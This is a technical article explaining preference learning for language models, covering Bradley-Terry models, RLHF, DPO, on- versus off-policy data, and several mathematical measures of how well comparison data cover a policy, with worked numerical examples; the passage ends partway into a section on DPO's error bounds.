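# Data coverage in preference learning and the case for on-policy comparison data

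## Learning from comparisons, with fixed or freshly generated responses

Preference learning is a stage in training large language models. Someone looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards the preferred kind of response. Developers usually run this stage last, after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. It is popular partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert answers.

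Even a large set of comparisons contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. Much of the theory of preference learning concerns the responses missing from that set, and whether it helps to compare responses the model generates during training.

### Policies, comparisons and hidden rewards

A prompt $x$ is the text given to the model, and a response $y$ is the text it produces, as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model gives each token a probability based on all the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi(y \mid x)$. This makes the model a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy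 and colleagues, 2024) treats a complete response as one action, a fair simplification because the only randomness in generating a response is the model's choice of tokens. The set of actions is then finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning. A comparison, or preference pair, consists of a prompt, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$.

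To learn from such pairs, one needs an assumption about how the labels arise. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

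If one response has reward 2 and the other has reward 1, the first wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. The worse response still wins about one time in four, so a single label is weak evidence. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give about 73%. A difference of 2 gives about 88%, and equal rewards give 50%.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Statisticians have long used it to rank competitors such as tennis players. Its simplicity limits the preferences it can represent. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, each with its own win probability, but the model has only nine free parameters with which to reproduce all 45. It also cannot represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C,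 and C to A. Most coverage theory sets that problem aside and assumes that a hidden reward exists.

Given the assumption, fitting a reward is a matter of logistic regression. A reward model $r_\phi$ is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model by adding a single layer on top. Training minimises, on average over the comparisons,

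$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

This loss is 0.31 when the network scores the winner one point above the loser and 1.31 when it scores the winner one point below.

### What the policy should maximise

The next step is to find a policy that earns high reward. Reward alone makes a poor target, because the learned reward is only an estimate, and a policy that chases it too far can get worse while its score keeps rising. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

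$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, the policy in training. This is the "reverse" KL. The forward KL inverts the ratio and averages over responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ instead. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

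This objective has an exact solution. For any prompt, the quantity inside $J$ can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

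A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaling so that they sum to one.

Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.8 and response B probability 0.2, and B's reward is one point higher. The optimal policy gives B probability of about 0.40 with $\beta = 1$, about 0.65 with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 0.999 with $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a modest difference in reward can therefore outweigh a large difference in reference probability. But if the reference policy gives a response probability zero, the optimal policy does too for any value of $\beta$, because it only multiplies the reference probability by a factor.

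### From the objective to DPO

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to add up. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), avoids the sum by working in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to increase the score minus the KL penalty.

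Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the sum with algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of policies alone. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, each response has the score $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. DPO adjusts the policy until these scores make the observed labels likely. Its loss is the average, over the comparisons,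 of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta$ replacing the separate network's score, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Gradient descent on this loss pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, weighting each pair by $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$. The weight is 0.88 when the loser scores two points above the winner and 0.12 when it scores two points below.

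The cancellation of $Z(x)$ reflects a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Adding an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to a reward function doesn't change the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The preference probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of such comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. A labeller who compares poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs gives no information about whether the poems are better than the proofs. This limit does no harm here. Rafailov and colleagues prove that reward functions that differ only by such an $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal policy, because the extra factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ is absorbed into $Z(x)$. They also show, under mild assumptions, that each family of equivalent rewards has a member of the form DPO uses, so the shortcut does not restrict which preferences DPO can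 express.

If the comparisons determined every reward difference, PPO and DPO would lead to the same policy. PPO typically needs a reward model, a value network (which predicts future reward) and the reference policy in memory beside the model being trained, and that model must generate new responses throughout training. DPO needs the policy, the reference policy and a file of comparisons. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that DPO avoids the usually slow step of generating responses during training, but that this may limit exploration and hurt the result.

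### Who wrote the responses, who labelled them, and when

Writers often call DPO "offline" and PPO "online" without further distinction. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), for instance, uses "online" for training on samples from the current policy and "offline" for training on fixed samples. This usage combines the source of the responses with the age of the labels, although the two can vary separately.

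Responses are on-policy if the current version of the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy if they came from anywhere else, such as another model, a human author, or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is organized around this distinction and separates it from the one between offline and online. In reinforcement learning, offline usually means that training uses a fixed dataset, and online that it keeps gathering new experience. For preference data, the natural version of this distinction concerns labels, which are offline if they all existed before training began and online if new ones arrive during training. Either kind of label can come from a person, a reward model, or a language model prompted to act as a judge.

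Responses do not stay on-policy as the model trains. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a response as on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy if training reuses it in a later round. In the original DPO recipe, the reference policy generates both responses and people label them. Training starts from that same policy, so the responses are the model's own at the first update, but not after the model changes.

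The gap often exists from the start of training because developers reuse public datasets. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in two responses from an unknown language model. They first fine-tuned their own model on the winning responses to bring it closer to the data. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish the initial shift, between the model that wrote the data and the model at the start of training, from a gradual shift that develops during training. Fine-tuning on the winning responses reduces only the initial shift.

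Iterative DPO addresses the gradual shift by repeating a cycle in which the current policy generates a batch of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO trains the policy on the comparisons. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, describe online DPO as nearly the same procedure, except that it collects one new pair per round, while iterative DPO collects a large batch and makes fewer updates. In their version, each round fits the policy to all the comparisons so far, so most of the data in a late round is off-policy by the strict definition. Guo and colleagues instead make each update on a batch that the current model has just generated.

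The labeller in these loops can be a person or a model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which Anthropic and Meta sent new models to paid annotators about once a week to collect fresh comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 project began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. However, people cannot label fast enough for continuous training. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or some 256,000 samples, to change a model's behaviour visibly. They used a language model as the judge, and other versions of iterative DPO use a reward model.

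| Method | Who wrote the responses | When the labels on them appear | Who or what labels them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | The reference policy or another model | Before training | People, in the original recipe |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | The current policy | During training, as scores | A reward model fitted to earlier human comparisons |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | The latest policy, in batches | Between rounds | A reward model, usually fitted to earlier comparisons |
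| Iterative training with new human labels | The latest policy, in batches | Between rounds | People |
| Online AI feedback | The current policy, at every step | At every step | A language-model judge |

### Fresh responses with old labels

The word "online" is most easily misleading when applied to reinforcement learning against a reward model. The policy generates fresh responses throughout training, but the reward model that scores them is usually trained beforehand and then held fixed. The only human judgements behind its scores are the original comparisons, and scoring more responses adds no new ones. If the reward model wrongly scores some type of response that was missing from its data, it will keep doing so however many examples the policy generates. *D2PO* (2024) describes such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences.

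Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the learner receives the true reward, as a program that learns chess by playing receives the actual result of each game. In RLHF, the policy instead receives an estimate of what people would prefer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that this estimate comes from the same comparisons an offline method would use. They conclude that one cannot simply assume live interaction has the same advantage in RLHF that it has elsewhere.

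Fresh responses can still be useful without fresh labels. Generating them shows which responses the policy now favours, and so which of the reward model's scores matter. Song and colleagues observe that the reverse KL penalty is an average over the current policy's own outputs, so measuring it or controlling it directly requires samples from that policy but no labels.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the age of the labels matters. They trained a model with online DPO twice. In one run, a large language model judged each new pair directly. In the other, the labels came from a reward model that had learned from the same large model's feedback and had already been used for reinforcement learning. The second version won fewer than 30% of head-to-head comparisons against the first, as judged by another language model, Gemini Pro. They attribute this to the reward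 model becoming outdated as the policy changed. That is plausible, but a reward model is also an imperfect copy of the judge it learned from, and might have done somewhat worse even on responses like those it was trained on.

### Responses that nobody compared

Fresh labels matter partly because old ones may not determine how new responses rank. The classical Bradley-Terry model gives each item a separate reward. Suppose labellers compare response A with B and C with D, all for the same prompt. Adding five points to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the probabilities of the observed labels, so the data cannot place the second pair above or below the first. A fifth response, E, that appears in no comparison could have any reward. Fang and colleagues state that rewards are determined, up to one overall constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. Even then, the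 estimated reward of an item that has won every comparison grows without bound.

By that standard, preference data for language models would be nearly useless, since most responses occur in only one comparison and most of those the model will later write occur in none. Learning is still possible because a single network with shared parameters scores every response, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other pairs it represents similarly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical guarantees do not extend to this setting. *ResponseRank* (2025) offers a looser rule, that learned rewards are meaningful only between responses whose features are connected by similar training comparisons.

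The same dependence exists in DPO, where it affects the policy directly. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a good response is missing from the comparisons, the loss contains no explicit signal to make it more likely. In the paper's idealised analysis, the response's probability does not change at all. In a real network it does change, because parameters are shared and probabilities must sum to one, but no label on that response determines whether it rises or falls. The practical question for both DPO and reward models is therefore what we can learn from a set of comparisons about a response that nobody compared.

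## Ways to measure how well data cover a policy

Coverage compares the distribution of responses that produced the data with the distribution a policy of interest would produce. Theorists have proposed many ways to measure it. For the same data, coverage can look adequate by some measures and extremely poor by others.

To compare these measures, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy, which also generates the responses that labellers compare, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The target policy, whose quality is in question, gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80.

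### How error on the data becomes error on a new policy

Suppose a reward model scores A and B correctly but misjudges C by one point. Its average error is 0.01 points over responses from the reference policy but 0.8 points over responses from the target policy, because the target produces C 80 times as often.

The general argument takes one line. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the data source gives to a response, and let $e(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on it. For a single prompt,

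$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e(y)\Big] \le \Big(\max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[e(y)].$$

The first step, called a change of measure, multiplies and divides by $\mu(y)$ to rewrite an average over one distribution as a weighted average over another. The last step replaces every ratio with the largest one. Training on the data keeps the right-hand average small, and the largest ratio limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes.

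The ratio sets only an upper limit. If the reward model had misjudged A instead, its average error would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.1. If the target produces a response that the data source never does, the ratio is infinite and sets no limit.

Comparisons show only differences in reward, so $e$ should strictly be the error in the predicted reward gap between two responses. The ratio stays the same if the second response comes from the data source in both averages, because its probability cancels.

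### From all policies to a single policy

The largest ratio is a concentrability coefficient. The idea comes from control problems in which each action affects what happens next. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) studies an algorithm that estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. It computes improved estimates at states sampled from a distribution $\mu$, fits a function to them, and repeats. The fit is accurate on average over $\mu$, but a policy based on it may visit quite different states. Errors also carry over from each round to the next.

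To limit the damage, Munos and Szepesvári compared $\mu$ with the states a policy could reach. Their $m$-step coefficient $c(m)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and all sequences of $m$ policies, between the probability of being in a state after $m$ steps and its probability under $\mu$. They then averaged over time:

$$C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m\ge 1} m\,\gamma^{m-1}\, c(m),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount applied to each further step. The weights sum to one. The bound on the final loss grows in proportion to $C$ if one measures average absolute error, and to $\sqrt{C}$ if one measures root-mean-square error.

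They also considered a simpler condition, that the probability of any next state, given any current state and action, is at most a fixed multiple of that state's probability under $\mu$. Noisy systems satisfy this easily, but deterministic systems with a continuous state space cannot. Text generation is deterministic because a prefix and a token determine the next prefix. With a finite vocabulary the multiple is finite, but it is at least one divided by the probability of the rarest prefix under $\mu$. Treating a whole response as one action removes the intermediate states, so only the ratio of response probabilities remains.

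Because $c(m)$ considers every sequence of policies, the data must cover everywhere that any policy might go. Munos and Szepesvári had a simulator and could choose $\mu$ to suit. An offline learner has to accept the data it receives. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, therefore worked with a weaker requirement that already existed in the literature. For a policy $\pi$, they define $C^\pi$ as the smallest number satisfying

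$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted frequency with which $\pi$ reaches $s$ and takes $a$. The all-policy coefficient is the maximum of $C^\pi$ over policies. The single-policy coefficient is $C^\pi$ for one policy worth competing with, usually the best. If states are prompts, actions are whole responses and the prompts follow the same distribution throughout, the ratio reduces to $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$.

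In the example, the target has a single-policy coefficient of 80. The all-policy coefficient is 100, since one possible policy always answers C. Song and colleagues call a finite all-policy coefficient "global coverage", and note that it holds if every response has at least some minimum probability above zero under the reference policy. For a language model with $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one response must have a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less, so the all-policy coefficient is at least $10^{470}$. Taking the maximum only over policies that training could produce may greatly reduce the coefficient, but nobody can list those policies.

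Single-policy coverage can be far better. If A is the best response, the policy that always answers A has a coefficient of $1/0.9$, or about 1.1. But a learner that simply picks the response with the highest estimated reward can still choose C, which appears so rarely that one lucky label can make it look best. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size of 500 samples or more, there is a problem with a coefficient of at most 1.1 on which choosing the option with the best observed average leaves a substantial error. Guarantees based on one policy's coverage generally need an algorithm that is cautious about rarely seen responses.

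For such an algorithm, with a single prompt and $N$ observed rewards, Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain an error bound of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $C^*$ is the best policy's coefficient. If $C^*$ rises from 1.1 to 100, keeping the same bound requires about 90 times as much data.

### The average ratio and the KL divergence

The worst ratio may come from a response that the target almost never produces. A less severe measure averages the ratio over the target's own responses:

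$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\Big] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

In the example this is about 64.1, nearly all of it from C. The average ratio is enough to transfer error from the data to the target if one measures the data error as a mean square. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}.$$

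For the reward model that is off by one point on C, the mean squared error on the data is 0.01. The bound is $\sqrt{64.1 \times 0.01}$, or 0.801, and the actual error is 0.8.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use this average as their coverage coefficient in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence, which they define as $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(\pi/\mu - 1)^2]$. Many textbooks omit the half, which makes the coefficient one plus the divergence. The coefficient is 1 when the two policies are identical and rises as they move apart. As with the worst ratio, one can compute it for a single policy or take the maximum over a class.

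The KL divergence averages the logarithms of the ratios, so large ratios stand out much less. In the example, the KL is about 3.3 nats (units of natural logarithm), the logarithm of the average ratio is 4.16, and the logarithm of the worst ratio is 4.38. The three always come in this order, from smallest to largest, so a KL of 3.3 implies that the worst ratio is at least $e^{3.3}$, or about 27, but sets no upper limit on it.

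The KL can be modest even when some probability ratios are very large, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the reference policy gives C a probability of only $10^{-10}$ and a new target gives it 0.01, leaving A and B in their old proportions. The KL is then 0.17 nats, much smaller than before, but the worst ratio is 100 million and the average ratio is about a million.

Song and colleagues nevertheless use the KL to define a form of coverage, because the standard training objective penalises it. Their local condition requires a worst ratio of at most $C_\varepsilon$ for every policy whose average KL from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon$. These policies form a "KL ball" of radius $\varepsilon$. In the original example, $C_\varepsilon$ is about 8 for a radius of 0.1 nats and about 82 for 3.3 nats. At 4.6 nats, the ball includes the policy that always answers C, and $C_\varepsilon$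 reaches its global value of 100.

The local coefficient is never larger than the global one, and an algorithm that controls its own KL needs only the local one. But Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially with the radius, so they have to assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small. In the changed example, a ball with a radius of only 0.2 nats contains a policy with a ratio above 100 million.

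### The coverage profile and best-of-N sampling

That large ratio applies to only 1% of the new target's responses. If no reward error exceeds one point, misjudging C can change the target's average score by at most 0.01. Because the KL understates the ratio and the worst ratio overstates the harm, a useful description should include both the size of the ratios and how often they occur.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, provide one with their coverage profile. For a policy $\pi$ and a data source $\mu$, it is

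$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \ge N\Big].$$

The profile is the share of the target's responses that are at least $N$ times as likely under the target as under the source. A smaller share means better coverage. In the original example, the profile is 0.9 at $N=1$, 0.8 at any $N$ from 2 to 80, and zero beyond that. In the changed example, it is only 0.01 over nearly the whole range of $N$ up to 100 million.

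The KL is the average of the log-ratio, while the profile describes its upper tail. Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\mu) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

A low KL therefore limits how often large ratios occur. The changed example comes very close to this limit at $N = 10^8$. In the original example the inequality is very loose. It guarantees a profile below 0.1 only when $N$ exceeds about $6\times10^{14}$, although the true profile is zero once $N$ passes 80.

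The $N$ comes from best-of-$N$ sampling, which improves answers without further training by drawing $N$ responses from the model and returning the one with the highest score. A response whose ratio is at most $N$ appears, on average, at least as often in $N$ draws from the source as in one draw from the target. So if nearly all the target's responses have ratios below $N$, about $N$ draws from the source should do nearly as well as the target. For tasks with a success-or-failure reward, Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall relative to the target is of order $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. The result assumes that the score used to choose among the draws is correct. A flawed reward model may pick the wrong response from a sample that contains a good one.

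Chen and colleagues introduced the profile to study pre-training, with the training text as $\pi$ and the trained model as $\mu$. On a graph reasoning task, they found that a model's KL could keep improving while its coverage got worse. For large $N$, the profile was a better predictor than the KL of whether at least one of $N$ attempts would succeed.

Rare responses explain part of the difference. Suppose a model learns by imitating 50 samples from the reference policy. There is a 61% chance that none of them is C. If so, a model that fits the samples exactly gives C zero probability. The KL from the reference policy to this model is infinite, even though the model leaves only 1% of the reference policy's responses uncovered.

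Sometimes the aim is simply to find a best response, with no particular target policy in mind. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this with response coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of optimal responses to prompt $x$. For one prompt this is the expected number of draws before an optimal response appears. If C is the only optimum, the reference policy's response coverage is 100. If B and C are equally good and both beat A, it falls to 10.

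If finding C takes 100 draws on average, 100 draws find it with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, and a 95% chance takes 299 draws. In general, best-of-$N$ sampling fails to find an optimum with probability at most the response coverage divided by $N$. Response coverage averages inverse probabilities, so a few hard prompts can dominate it. For example, one prompt in a thousand with a success probability of one in a million adds 1,000 to the average. Response coverage is also specific to a policy and can worsen during training even as reward improves, which the 2026 paper calls coverage collapse.

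### Coverage through shared features

All these ratios treat C as a separate item, so they count only data that contain C as informative about it. But a reward model with shared parameters can also learn about C from comparisons of A with B. For linear models, we can work out exactly when this happens.

Let the reward be $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known vector of features and $\theta$ is the unknown vector of weights. Comparing two responses gives information about $\theta$ only in the direction of the difference between their features, $\Delta\phi$. The matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_\mu[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$ records how much the data vary in each direction. To judge how much better the target is than the data source, one needs the reward difference in the direction $v = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_\mu[\phi]$. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate of $\theta$,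 then

$$|v^\top(\hat\theta - \theta)| \le \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}\;\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta)}.$$

The last factor is the root-mean-square error on reward gaps in the data. The quantity $v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$ is the feature-coverage coefficient, which has the same role as the earlier average ratio. It is large when the target differs from the source in a direction along which the compared responses hardly vary.

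Suppose one feature explains the reward in the example, with values 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C. The feature coefficient is then about 10.7, while the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues (2025) define it, is 31.6. The feature coefficient never exceeds this divergence, and the two are equal if every response has its own feature.

If we remove C from the data entirely and give its 1% to A, the probability ratio becomes infinite, but the feature coefficient rises only to about 16, because comparisons of A with B still reveal the value of the feature. This result assumes that the same feature explains C. If C is good or bad for some reason that A and B don't share, comparisons between A and B won't show it, however many there are. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues note that feature coverage improves on concentrability but is specific to linear models.

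### The best coverage any data source could give

Poor coverage may be the fault of the data source, or it may be unavoidable because the policies under consideration differ so much. Coverability separates these cases by choosing the best possible source for a class of policies $\Pi$:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

For a single prompt, the source $\mu$ that minimizes $C$ gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that any policy in the class gives it. If $\pi(y)\le C\mu(y)$ for every policy in the class, then the highest probability that any of them gives to $y$ is also at most $C\mu(y)$. Summing over responses shows that $C$ is at least the sum of those highest probabilities, and this source achieves that minimum. For the reference and target policies, the sum is $0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.8$,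 so the source gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.50, 0.06 and 0.44.

Taking half the responses from each policy is much simpler and almost as good, with a worst ratio of 1.98, compared with 80 for the reference policy alone. The poor coverage in this case comes from collecting data with only one of the two policies. Coverability therefore matters most to methods that can choose what to sample next. It never exceeds the number of policies in the class, but for the class of all policies it equals the number of possible responses, or $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens.

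### Long responses and unfamiliar prompts

The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token of a response is 10% more likely under the target than under the source, the ratio is about 13,800 after 100 tokens and about $5\times10^{20}$ after 500. The log-ratio grows only in proportion to length, reaching 9.5 after 100 tokens, which is another reason KL values can look small when the ratios are huge.

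A long response does not necessarily have a large ratio. If two policies agree on all but three tokens, and the target makes each of those 4.3 times as likely, the ratio is about 80 for a response of any length. Chen and colleagues observe that most tokens are nearly determined by the text before them and only a few are pivotal. In their graph experiments, the KL grew in proportion to response length, while the coverage profile at the end of training did not. This is encouraging, but those models were imitating the distribution they were compared against. Preference training deliberately moves a policy away from its source, so the differences may accumulate over more tokens.

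The data must also cover the prompts. For a single optimal response $y^*$ to each prompt, the coefficient that Rashidinejad and colleagues use factors into two parts:

$$\frac{\rho(x)}{\mu(x,y^*)} = \frac{\rho(x)}{\mu(x)}\times\frac{1}{\mu(y^*\mid x)},$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the probability of the prompt in use and $\mu(x)$ its probability in the data. If the example's prompt makes up 10% of use but 1% of the data, the first factor is 10. With C as the only optimum, the second is 100, and the combined coefficient is 1,000.

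Most analyses of preference learning assume that prompts in training and use come from the same distribution, which sets the first factor to one. This assumption is easily violated, for instance when a model trained on casual conversation later receives legal questions. Sampling new responses to the old prompts can improve only the second factor.

### Estimating coverage for a real language model

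The obstacles to calculating these numbers differ from one measure to another.

| Measure | Value in the example | What one needs to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst ratio | 80 | Both policies' probabilities for every response |
| All-policy worst ratio | 100 | The source's probability for its least likely response |
| Worst ratio in a KL ball of 3.3 nats | 82 | The largest ratio of any policy in the ball |
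| Average ratio | 64.1 | Both policies' probabilities, and enough samples to catch rare large ratios |
| KL divergence | 3.3 nats | Both policies' probabilities on samples from the target |
| Coverage profile at $N=50$ | 0.8 | The same |
| Response coverage, if only C is optimal | 100 | Which responses are optimal, and their total probability |
| Feature coverage, with one feature | 10.7 | Features that truly determine the reward |
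| Coverability of the two policies | 1.8 | The highest probability any policy in the class gives each response |

If both models are available, the ratio for any one response is easy to calculate by running each model over the text and multiplying the token ratios. A developer whose reference policy wrote the data can therefore sample from the trained policy and estimate its KL and much of its coverage profile. Chen and colleagues stress that neither can be estimated in general, because the probabilities of the data distribution are unknown, but they make an exception for data from a teacher network whose probabilities are available. Public preference datasets often lack these probabilities. For example, Rafailov and colleagues used dialogues from an unknown model.

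An estimate from a sample can be far off even when every probability is available. In the changed example, the average ratio is about a million, but all the large ratios come from C, which makes up 1% of the target's responses. A sample of 50 responses has a 61% chance of missing C, and the estimate is then about 0.99. Finding the worst ratio is even harder, because a response outside the sample could have a worse one.

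Coverage of the optimal policy can't be measured directly before training, because that policy isn't yet known. For the KL-penalised objective, if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy gives any response at most $e^{R/\beta}$ times the probability that the reference policy gives it. With $R=1$, this limit is about 2.7 for $\beta=1$ and 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. The limit applies only to the optimal policy, so a policy trained on finite data can exceed it.

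Response coverage is most practical for tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check each answer. Open-ended conversation has no agreed set of optimal responses. Even for checkable tasks, the average depends most on prompts where the model almost never succeeds, and a limited sample may contain no successes on them.

In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends estimating substitutes for coverage before relying on a policy learned from fixed data. One is the ridge leverage score, $\phi^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi$, where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable. The score is high when a response's features point in a direction the data barely cover. A developer could calculate it from a reward model's last layer without knowing who wrote the data. But a network's features change during training and may omit whatever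 makes a new response bad, so a low leverage score is weak evidence that the reward model's rating of that response is accurate.

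## When a fixed set of comparisons is enough for DPO

DPO and RLHF start from the same comparisons and have the same objective, but only RLHF generates responses during training. Song and colleagues argue that, because of this difference, DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, while RLHF needs to cover only policies fairly close to the reference policy. Later theory still relies on this result. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites it for the difference between offline DPO and online RLHF. The result's practical importance depends on its assumptions, some of which favour RLHF.

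### Two error bounds

Song and colleagues assume that the reference policy generates the compared responses, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward $r^*$ lies between $-R$ and $R$. In RLHF, the learned reward $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. In DPO, it is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. They also assume that $\hat r$ has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the data.

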